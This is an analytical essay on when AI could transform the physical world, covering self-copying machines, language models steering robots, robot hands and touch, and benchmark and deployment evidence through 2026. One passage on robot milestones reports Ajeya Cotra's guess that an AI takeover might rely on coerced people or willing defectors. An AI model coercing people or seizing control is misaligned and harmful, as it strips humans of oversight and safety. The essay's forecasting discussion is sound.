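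Davidson and Hadshar use these examples to estimate that robots and other machines could eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss the argument for weekly doubling in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman similarly suggests that because some complex organisms copy themselves in days, a machine economy doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate. Forethought tentatively estimates a doubling time of about a year for the first fully automated robot factories.

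The term "upper bound" is misleading, as Davidson later accepted. Evolution did not select fruit flies to build an industrial economy as fast as possible, so engineers might design something faster. The true limit could also be slower, because each of these organisms does only part of what an industrial economy does. Fruit flies can't make steel, for example. The organisms are better evidence of what is physically possible than of where the limit lies.

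One missing part is a way to control the machines. Machines that only copied themselves would be of little use, so they would also have to make the tools that make everything else. Davidson and Hadshar suggest building in an instinct to stop multiplying and start constructing, or a way to receive instructions from AI. Shulman points out that nobody can copy a file into an animal's brain, because each brain grows with its own random connections. A computer chip takes far more effort to make but can run an existing AI immediately.

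Energy also limits how fast such an industry could grow. Bacteria can double in under an hour partly because their food already contains the energy they need. An industry running on solar power has to build its own panels, and Shulman says that even thin-film panels in very sunny places take about two-thirds of a year to generate the energy used to make them. An industry that depended on those panels could not keep doubling every week, however small its robots were. Shulman expects future technology to cut that time to about a month, and cyanobacteria show that much faster solar-powered growth is physically possible.

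### How long it would take to develop them

We can't infer from these organisms how long it would take to invent a useful machine that copies itself. People knew from birds for thousands of years that flight was possible, but the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. Lee notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. He thinks the same could be true of a hand that heals after a cut.

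Superintelligent AI could presumably do the design work much faster than people. How much that helps depends on how much it can learn from theory and simulation rather than from experiments, which take time and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology after robot factories, and note that some technologies may not advance quickly until an industrial explosion has provided the infrastructure for experiments. If nanotechnology is one of them, AI would need robots to develop it, so it would not let AI skip robots. People also dispute whether the most ambitious designs, which would build objects with atomic precision without using biology, would work at all. Shulman bets that technology can surpass biology in some important ways, but prefers not to rest his argument on that.

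Cotra and Lee agree that this route is possible but disagree about how fast it would be. Cotra thinks a very low probability is hard to justify. Lee expects that enough smart AI would eventually "figure something out", but thinks it could take decades and a new technological paradigm. Neither gives a probability for this route alone. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI by any route within twenty years below 10%, so his probability for this one must also be below 10%. Cotra's could be much higher, though her ten-year forecast seems to rest mainly on more ordinary automation.

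### Which milestones would still need robots

If AI can direct human workers, robots matter less for the earlier milestones. Reaching AGI takes few robots anyway, and AI somewhat short of AGI might still coach new electricians and builders well enough to ease a shortage of data centres. Explosive growth could begin with people doing the physical work, and perhaps last several years. For growth to continue at that pace, robots or other self-copying machines would have to take over before the one-time gain from directing human labour ran out.

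By definition, neither full automation nor self-sufficient AI can depend on human physical labor. People could only speed up those milestones by building the machines that replace them. But an AI takeover might not require full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks that if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, AIs might rely on people they had coerced or on willing defectors.

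If AI developed tiny machines, they could let it become self-sufficient without conventional robots, and could also sustain explosive growth. Automating all labour is harder, because something the size of a bacterium can't lay bricks or lift a hospital patient. The tiny machines would have to build or grow larger ones that could, so robots of some kind would still arrive, though later and perhaps very quickly. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, and thinks it could develop tiny machines within a year or two, has little reason to change a forecast of self-sufficient AI because of a disappointing year for humanoid robots. Progress in robotics still matters to the forecast for Lee, who thinks the same work could take decades.

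## Whether AI that can do desk work could also operate robots

Unless AI finds a way around robots, its effect on the physical world depends on how well it can operate them. Some forecasters expect any AI that can do all remote work to be good at this too, so they add little time for robots to their AGI dates. Binder makes the fullest case for this view. It has four steps:

1. Doing every remote job requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job, so AI that can do all those jobs will have the skills to operate machines.
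2. People already do skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines.
3. Existing bodies, or ones that engineers could easily build, are therefore good enough once they have a competent controller.
4. Capable robots will therefore follow soon after AGI.

In *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as, among other things, capable of "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice". An unnamed commenter on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argued that after an intelligence explosion, "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". The commenter reasoned that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI that had surpassed them should do better. If this is right, today's robots are limited by "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies", in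 the terms of Cotra and Lee's interview, and better AI would fix the problem.

### Whether desk work teaches the right skills

A person can steer a robot from another city through a computer, so AI that can do all remote computer work can, by definition, steer robots at least as well as a person with the same equipment. Someone could define AGI more narrowly, to cover programming and paperwork but not operating machines. Binder considers such an AI possible but unlikely, because the skills it would need for the rest of remote work should be enough to learn to operate most machines. People become passable at operating a machine within hours and proficient within months, and he expects AI to do the same. He also expects it to pick up a tradesman's unwritten know-how, since office jobs depend on such knowledge too.

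The definition doesn't establish when such AI will arrive, and many early forecasts are for something narrower. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts AI that can automate all white-collar work, little of which requires correcting a movement within a tenth of a second. Binder gives mechanical engineering and animation as examples of remote jobs that demand the relevant skills. Both require spatial reasoning, but an engineer can take a night to check a drawing before anyone cuts metal. AI could therefore take over most office jobs while still operating cranes poorly. A forecaster who expects office work to be automated in 2028 needs a separate reason to expect AI that can operate robots competently that year.

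### Language models at the controls

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models in an experiment designed so that failures could hardly be blamed on the robot's body. Each model controlled a small wheeled robot with no arms, using tools for driving, taking photographs, reading a map and exchanging messages. The job was to deliver butter in a home or office, which meant finding some packages, working out which one held butter, taking it to a person and waiting until the person had picked it up. Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts, or 40%. Three people who steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the layout in advance, averaged 95%.

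People could do the job with the same robot, so the models failed because they lacked judgement and a sense of direction. Claude Opus 4.1 kept turning to get a better view of the packages until it lost track of where it was and gave up. In another task, the recipient had moved from the spot marked on the map. The human operators always noticed and asked where the person was, but no model did so in any attempt. A version of Gemini that Google had trained to reason about physical settings scored 27%, lower than the ordinary version.

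Those models are now more than a year old. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, some of them newer, on several kinds of robot, mostly in simulation. The results depended heavily on how much of the control the model had to do itself. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model tested.

| What the model had to do | Result |
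|---|---|
| Stand a humanoid up from the floor by controlling its joints | Never succeeded, nor did any other model |
| Guide a robot arm step by step through 40 kitchen tasks | Completed 5.5% of attempts |
| Do the same in ten of those tasks | 6% |
| Do those ten tasks with a cursor that names the object under it and gives the distance | 32% |
| Steer a four-legged robot that already had a walking controller | 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks |

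The cursor made the model about five times as successful without making the arm any stronger, more precise or more sensitive. Much of the model's difficulty was apparently in working out where things were. On the four-legged robot, a compass reading helped more than most extra camera views.

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposes arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. Every language model did far better with MolmoAct than alone, but worse than MolmoAct did by itself, because the language models overrode correct proposals. Berman and colleagues then tested the models on three unfamiliar tasks that MolmoAct had never completed. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share of them, though each model had only 36 attempts.

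Speed is a separate problem. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 corrections a second, but current models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues avoided this problem by pausing the simulated world while the model thought. Binder argues that a large model can leave the corrections to a small, fast controller and make the slower decisions itself. This arrangement worked best in these experiments.

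The tests give less support to the claim about learning on the job. When Berman and colleagues kept only the beginning and the last few steps of a model's record of a robot arm task, most models did no worse, so they had evidently been learning little from the middle. In another test, the models had to plan a walk down an L-shaped corridor from a map, with no camera. Mythos Preview learned to do this after one practice run, but it never succeeded on a longer course, even after twenty.

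Other researchers have the models write programs for the robot instead of choosing each movement. *CaP-X* (2026) compared twelve models and found that their success depended heavily on ready-made commands designed by people, falling as the researchers took those commands away. The same project reached near-human reliability on several tasks, including some on real robots, by improving the procedure for using the models, without further training. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a fairly small model running on one workstation adapted instructions written for one object to others, writing extra code for vision and control as needed. *CodeActionBench* (2026) removes most of the help, giving the model no object coordinates or ready-made plans for its 25 tasks. A hidden program checks whether the objects ended up in the right place, independently of the model's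 own assessment.

None of the tested models could do all remote work, so their failures don't refute Binder, who himself says that current systems are not close to AGI. But they do show that a model can be excellent at programming and still steer a robot badly. When Berman and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot, it dragged a rubbish bin down a corridor, and every model they tried failed to steer the robot once around the office. The gap is shrinking, though. Mythos Preview reached a combined score of 0.39 on most of the tests, compared with 0.12 for Claude Opus 4, the weakest model tested. I would be surprised if AI still struggled to navigate and find objects long after it could do everything else a remote worker does.

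### Whether general models could overtake robot models

Most capable robots run on models that companies train specially for them. Amelia Michael, who writes about AI and robotics, argues that progress in these robot models is only weakly connected to progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Robot companies often use a small general model to interpret instructions and recognise objects. The one in Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the one in Figure's Helix has 7 billion, both tiny by current standards. Once a model can reliably tell a cup from a plate, a more capable one does little to improve how the arm moves.

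Michael thinks that could change abruptly once frontier models pass some threshold. They might become fast and capable enough to control robots themselves, probably by calling on simpler controllers for quick movements. They might also build much more realistic simulations for training robots, work out from ordinary videos how a robot could copy the people in them, or invent better training methods. None of these would necessarily require much new data from real robots, so a forecast that extrapolates from how fast robot companies collect data could be far too slow.

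She thinks this prediction could be wrong. Good robot control may need more real-world data than anyone has, including data that people can gather only by steering robots for long hours. Coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but have not dramatically sped up robotics, which she counts as possible evidence for this view. Specialised robot models may also become good enough first, in which case help from frontier models would hardly matter.

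The experiments with language models support her first route, at least for slow tasks with a good low-level controller. They provide much less evidence about simulation, which matters more for dexterity, because simulators get friction and contact wrong.

### Why cheap remote labour is rare

If existing robot bodies were good enough, companies should already be able to fill jobs in rich countries with robots steered by people in poor countries. Plenty of people there would accept such work for a dollar or two an hour. A few companies have tried something similar. Olson's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* describes Alfie, a prototype from the London startup Prosper Robotics, which gamers in the Philippines steered with virtual reality headsets. But the practice is still rare, which counts against the view that the body is the easy part of building a useful robot.

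The engineering website Wevolver gives an economic explanation, which is that someone has to work for every minute the robot works. The robot therefore doesn't multiply anyone's effort, and its main advantage is keeping people out of danger.

Some invented but reasonable numbers show how much this explains. Suppose an operator earns $2 an hour and, using the robot, works at a quarter of normal speed. A job that normally takes an hour then takes four and costs $8 in wages. If a local worker would charge $13 for it, the robot saves $5 every four hours, or $1.25 an hour. A $20,000 robot would have to run for 16,000 hours, nearly two years without a break, to pay for itself. If AI steered the robot at the same speed for almost nothing, the saving would be about $3.25 an hour, and the robot would pay for itself in about eight and a half months of nonstop use.

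Remote labour could therefore be unprofitable even if the robot can do the job. AI would make the economics much better, but it would not make a fragile robot last longer. The rarity of remote labour is stronger evidence that robots are slow and break down than that they can't do the work.

Demonstrations support the same conclusion. Binder mentions a test in which a remote operator used NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The robot was slow and clumsy, and the test didn't include tasks like digging a trench or using a power drill. He thinks building stronger, tougher machines would take only ordinary engineering, since industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kg.

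### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks the body is a much larger problem. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on the hand's touch receptors, which number about 17,000, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Robot hands with jointed fingers have never been strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

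Brooks doubts that more training will solve this, because companies such as Tesla and Figure train their humanoids largely on video, which doesn't record force or touch. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech only after telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to hear to understand it. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He believes the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors ask him why it doesn't make humanoids.

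His most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long.

But she did light the match, and Binder uses the same kind of evidence to argue that people can do most things without fine touch, if slowly. Binder also notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. Slowness matters less for robots because they can work longer hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, three and a half times a 40-hour week, which nearly makes up for being four times as slow. Epoch AI estimates that today's robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people.

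The comparison with people makes the robots look somewhat better than they should. The woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, and she had used matches before with full sensation. Amputees also have human brains, so their example supports Binder only if AI becomes as good at improvising as they are.

His other reply is that machines don't have to work the way people do. Engineers can bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip it. Automatic screwdrivers can already detect a crooked screw from the resistance, and builders can assemble whole power rooms in a factory, then install them on site. Engineers can also design connectors that a clumsy machine can push together.

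That answers much of Brooks's argument, which is about humanoids that companies expect to take over human jobs without any change to the workplace. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they won't look like people or today's models. He and Binder still disagree about factories. Brooks has visited well over a hundred and says he saw work as delicate as lighting a match in all of them. Binder thinks special machines can do most of the delicate work, leaving only coarse handling. He makes an exception for wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable in cars and other machines, which people still route almost entirely by hand. He is also unsure about work done by feel, such as reaching behind a panel to fasten a connector that nobody can see.

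### How much of the work needs hands

Binder has tried to measure how much these difficult jobs matter. He used the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate what the economy would look like if chips and robots replaced human labour and everything went into expanding the economy. It would consist mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry, with almost no waiters or teachers. He then used O*NET, a US database of what workers do, to find the tasks in each remaining occupation, weighted each task by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the tasks by what automating them would require.

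| Kind of task | Share of labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work that is no longer needed | Over half | AI with no body |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines | 6% | AI and sensors added to the machine |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robots |

About half of the work in the last row is done in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18%, or 6% of all labour, is installation, maintenance and repair, which Binder considers the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different. He guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of tasks.

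These figures rest on one person's classification, and someone else might sort the tasks differently. Binder says that he has not graded the construction tasks one by one, so his optimism about them is a general impression. The tasks are also weighted by numbers of people rather than hours, so a welder's paperwork can count for as much as the welding, which could make the share of physical work look too small. An electrician's tasks are also hard to separate, because AI running in a data centre can read the wiring diagram, but a person or machine still has to be in the building.

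Even so, the breakdown helps show how good robots would have to be. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. By the same reasoning, production could only triple if robots could do none of the work that needs movement and dexterity, but could grow about seventeenfold if they could do all of it except installation and repair. At 30% a year, explosive growth would last roughly four years in the first case and nearly eleven in the second. These estimates assume that former office workers could learn to repair transformers, perhaps with AI coaching.

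### Building better bodies after AGI

Tasks that existing robots can't do would need better hardware, and Inference Magazine argues that intelligence alone can't produce it quickly. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand, one of the most advanced five-fingered robot hands, can carry 4 kg. One robot hand on the market is advertised as having 17 touch sensors, and another has 94.

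ARIA, a British research agency, is funding attempts to do better. One team is developing an electronic skin that conducts more electricity when something presses on it. Another is making artificial muscle from a rubbery material that contracts when current runs through it, but so far this takes a very high voltage. Others want to replace heavy gearboxes with magnets. AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts for all of these projects. But Inference Magazine doubts that a simulation could show how well a new skin would survive a month of hard use, so researchers would have to make the skin and use it until it wore out.

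Suppose a good robot hand takes ten rounds of redesign and each version needs a month of testing. The tests alone would take ten months, no matter how quickly AI designs each version. Trying a hundred designs at once might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take a month.

Binder accepts that the work would take real engineering but thinks it needs little new science. AI operators could report exactly where a robot was failing and help redesign it. He also expects building enough robots and factories to take several years, so much of the redesign could happen during that period and add little to the total time.

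Inference Magazine says the change "won't be overnight" but doesn't estimate the delay. Ten months of testing, or even several years, would not explain why two forecasters disagree by decades. Someone who expects capable robots decades after AGI must believe something stronger. They might think that a good artificial hand requires materials nobody knows how to make, or that too much essential work must be done by touch for redesigned factories to avoid it.

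## What robots can do reliably now

Forecasts of when capable robots will arrive depend on what people think robots can do today, and people draw very different conclusions from the same videos. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, assesses current robots more carefully. It covers 14 tasks in industry, the home and navigation, and looks for the best robot of any shape at each one. It counts only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow scripts.

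Each task received one of five grades. "Early research stage" means robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have done most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use on a limited scale. "Production deployment" means commercial use that has proved its economic value and meets the field's standards for safety and quality. The table gives the grades as of February 2026.

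| Task | Grade | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Pick items of varied weight and fragility | Production deployment | Worked in commercial warehouses |
| Navigate underwater | Production deployment | Surveyed seabeds, cables and pipes for several years |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Served small zones in a handful of cities |
| Transport a person inside a building | Pilot deployment | Carried airport passengers in self-driving wheelchairs |
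| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Worked for an hour in an uncut video |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts, 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Made beds and put clothes away in unfamiliar homes, often after several tries |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Plugged connectors into easily reached ports |
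| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Turned keys and put earphones in their case |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water, some of it onto leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but never did the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, but never closed one |
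| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioned planks while a person drove the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat and made a sandwich, but no pasta or salad |

Three of the four tasks that robots were doing outside the laboratory are kinds of navigation. Navigation requires less precision than handling objects, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Mines already use thousands of self-driving trucks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes self-driving vehicles as a notable exception to robots' difficulties in unstructured places. Battery life is still a problem, since the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours.

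### Four handling tasks compared

Warehouse picking is the only kind of handling that reached the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage and stows them at close to human speed, gripping a book differently from a bag of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These robots handle thousands of kinds of object, but their workplaces make the job easier and they still need some human help. Vulcan works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it gets stuck, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container.

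The best evidence on package sorting was an hour-long video of a humanoid robot made by the company Figure. The robot turned parcels to expose their barcodes and spread out plastic packages so a scanner could read them. It was about 95% accurate and recovered when it struggled, but it took about four times as long as an average worker. Figure did not show it handling other types or sizes of package.

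Physical Intelligence, which makes robot foundation models, showed a robot opening a lockbox and a door with keys, about five times slower than a person. The robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on those locks. The company did not show it opening any other locks.

Furniture assembly was so far from working that a success rate would mean little. In the closest attempt, from Berkeley, the robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. Assembling a dressing table takes many different actions in a row, and the number of actions is a large part of the difficulty.

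### How small failures add up

As in o-ring production, a small failure rate at each step becomes a large one over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time. If failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them, it completes the job with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

At 99% per step the figure is 90%, and at 99.9% it is 99%.

A robot that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish the job. If it detects every mistake and gets one more try with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the ten-step job 97.5% of the time. If it detects only half its mistakes, the job succeeds about 77% of the time.

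Failures may not be independent either. A robot might do every step correctly in 95% of homes but fail at every step in the other 5%, because its cameras don't work in the lighting there. Its average success rate per step would still be 95%, but it would complete 95% of ten-step jobs, rather than the 60% expected if failures were independent, and the same 5% of customers would bear all the failures.

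The failure rate also determines how many people a workplace still needs. If a robot picks 300 items an hour and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure, then at 95% reliability the failures take up half an hour of the person's time every hour, so one person can look after two robots. At 99%, one person can look after ten, and at 99.9%, a hundred. These numbers are invented, but they show why companies work so hard on the last percentage point, which is almost invisible in a video.

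### What a demonstration can hide

A video of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much help the robot had. In some of the cooking demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. The home robot NEO was apparently under remote control in a video of it watering plants. At the World Humanoid Robot Games, an annual contest in Beijing, robots doing practical tasks generally earn full credit if they act alone and half if somebody steers them, according to Gizmodo.

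Even honest tests are often too short. A robot that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. The chipmaker NVIDIA calculates that it takes about 1,000 trials to measure a success rate near 90% to within two percentage points. Most published benchmarks, it says, run too few trials to show which of two policies is better. (A policy is the trained program that controls a robot.)

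Commercial announcements can also mislead. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

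### The Humanoid Olympic Games

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself doing chores to create *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five events. The challenges included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot had to work autonomously, in one uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

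Holson chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques. At the time, robots mostly imitated short activities that a person had steered them through hundreds of times. They had little or no sense of force or touch, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and, he guessed, were accurate to 1 to 3 cm. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, and three to ten years before they could hang up a dress shirt.

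Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots doing most of these tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 of the 15. The company adapted an existing model with less than nine hours of new data for most tasks, and says this was not a focused research project. The robots had no force sensors. Holson explains that the one spreading peanut butter judged the pressure by watching the knife squash the bread. The shirt task was impossible because the gripper didn't fit inside the sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbade.

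People who expect fast progress can make a strong case from these results. Holson, an expert, picked the tasks to be difficult, and by his own estimate robots completed nearly all of them 15 months early. Others soon went further. gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that by April the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot that peeled an orange with its bare hands. It also unlocked a lock 25% quicker than Physical Intelligence's robot, which would still make it about four times slower than a person. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

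The same results also give reasons for scepticism. On average, Physical Intelligence's robots completed their tasks in only 52% of attempts, and got 72% of the way through. The company also adapted its model to each task separately. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He pointed out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

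The episode is good evidence that robots now learn new skills much faster than an expert expected. It provides little evidence of how soon they will be dependable, because a medal takes only one success and a product has to work thousands of times for strangers.

Holson has since set a harder round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which includes putting on a duvet cover and hammering in a nail. He dropped the ban on sped-up videos because he couldn't get robot companies to comply. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at the Beijing games in August 2026 broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. The sprinters also had trouble stopping. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes officials putting out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier at the end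 of the 100 metres.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The best new evidence on housework comes from Figure, which in September 2026 published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 56% of the trials. A version not first trained on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour completed 9%.

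The scoring was strict. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, but had never seen these homes, toys, towels or bedclothes. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or about 56%. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more if trials in the same home tend to fail together.

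To finish 56% of rooms with 14 toys each, the robot would need to succeed about 96% of the time per toy, since 0.96^14 is roughly 0.56. At 99% per toy, it would have finished 87% of the rooms. The robot may therefore be closer to a useful level than 56% suggests if Figure can remove the remaining failures, but removing the remaining failures was the slow part of developing self-driving cars.

Stanford HAI found a much lower success rate, with robots failing about 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Figure chose only three chores and trained its robots to do them, so the two results don't show that success rose from 12% in April to 56% in September.

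Early in 2026, Rintamaki predicted in *The One Nine Thesis* that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. With less than a month left, Figure's result is well short of that, even for three familiar chores. But the test strengthens the evidence that tidying and towel folding can transfer to new homes. Both tasks probably still belong in the "validated in lab" grade, since Figure rented the homes for an experiment and wasn't doing the chores for customers.

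### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so shared benchmarks are a useful check. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tests submitted policies on real robots and releases recordings of every test. In February 2026 the best policy listed in Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* was DM0, which succeeded only 37% of the time. That was about twice the 18% scored by Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released ten months earlier, which was itself double the 9% scored by the company's older π0.

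Later tests looked more closely at unfamiliar conditions. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoids that have to walk and handle objects. The policy that did best on new tasks succeeded in only 25% of attempts at them, compared with 80% on tasks from its training. No policy averaged more than 15.5% success in unfamiliar scenes. Policies that performed about equally well on single actions differed more when they had to combine several, as we would expect if errors compound.

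In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, the developers' own policy scored 54% in familiar conditions and 34% in unfamiliar ones. Policies rarely plugged in a charger or drove a screw, though they often completed part of the task. These results give little reason to raise the grades for inserting cables and small objects.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robot policies could handle everyday physical situations without extra training, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. When something hid or covered the object they had to pick up, success fell below 20%. Policies with quite different designs tended to fail in the same ways, so a factory could not avoid the problem just by keeping a second brand of robot as a backup.

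These scores may understate the best robots. Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release or submit, and some of the tests rely on imperfect simulators. A policy also does worse on a benchmark than it would after a few hours of practice on the exact job, which is how most companies would use it. But for robots to do most manual work soon, they would have to cope with new situations, and they do poorly at that on every benchmark.

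### Robots at work in late 2026

Robots have advanced further in factories and warehouses than in homes. According to the investment researchers Sacra, Figure's humanoids helped build more than 30,000 BMW cars. The work exposed weaknesses in the forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next model. Since then, 40 of the new robots have gone to the same plant. The weaknesses fit Lee's worry about durability, but the redesign shows that a company can find and fix such faults within one product generation.

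Other projects are at an earlier stage. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put the robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) lists a pilot at the farm-machinery maker AGCO. Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) reports that Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid, but customers may not get the first ones until 2027.

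Amazon is further ahead with robots that look less human. In June it unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that takes conversational instructions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). By December, Amazon was running a new 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The model is many times larger than the general models inside π0 and Helix. Amazon has over a million robots, most with limited autonomy.

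Humanoid sales are a poor guide to how much work the robots do. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the recent growth in shipments to theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot can be worth its price without doing any manual labour. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor quoted by OPB, would rather measure progress by how long humanoids work autonomously in warehouses and factories and whether they create economic value.

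None of this clearly justifies raising the grade of any of the 14 tasks. Package sorting is the strongest candidate and could become a pilot deployment if the warehouse trials go well.

### Why transfer matters more than speed

Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can make up for much of its slowness in a factory by working longer hours, and at home it can fold the laundry while everybody is out. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) names generalization as the main obstacle, rather than dexterity. Generalization means doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

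Without transfer, every new job requires another round of data collection and testing. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data as the one before. A typical Olympic task took nine hours of data, so a robot might need 90 hours to handle new objects and 900 to handle new rooms as well, which is nearly half a working year of somebody steering a robot. The cost is trivial for stacking shelves, which millions of people do, but may be too high for repairing a type of pump that only forty factories own. Many of the installation and repair jobs that Binder considers hardest to automate are probably similarly specialized.

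Forecasters can agree about how well today's robots perform and still disagree about when all labour will be automated. Those who expect robots to transfer what they learn to new tasks can expect them to enter thousands of occupations at about the same time. The others must add up the time needed to train robots for one occupation after another, so they get a much later date.

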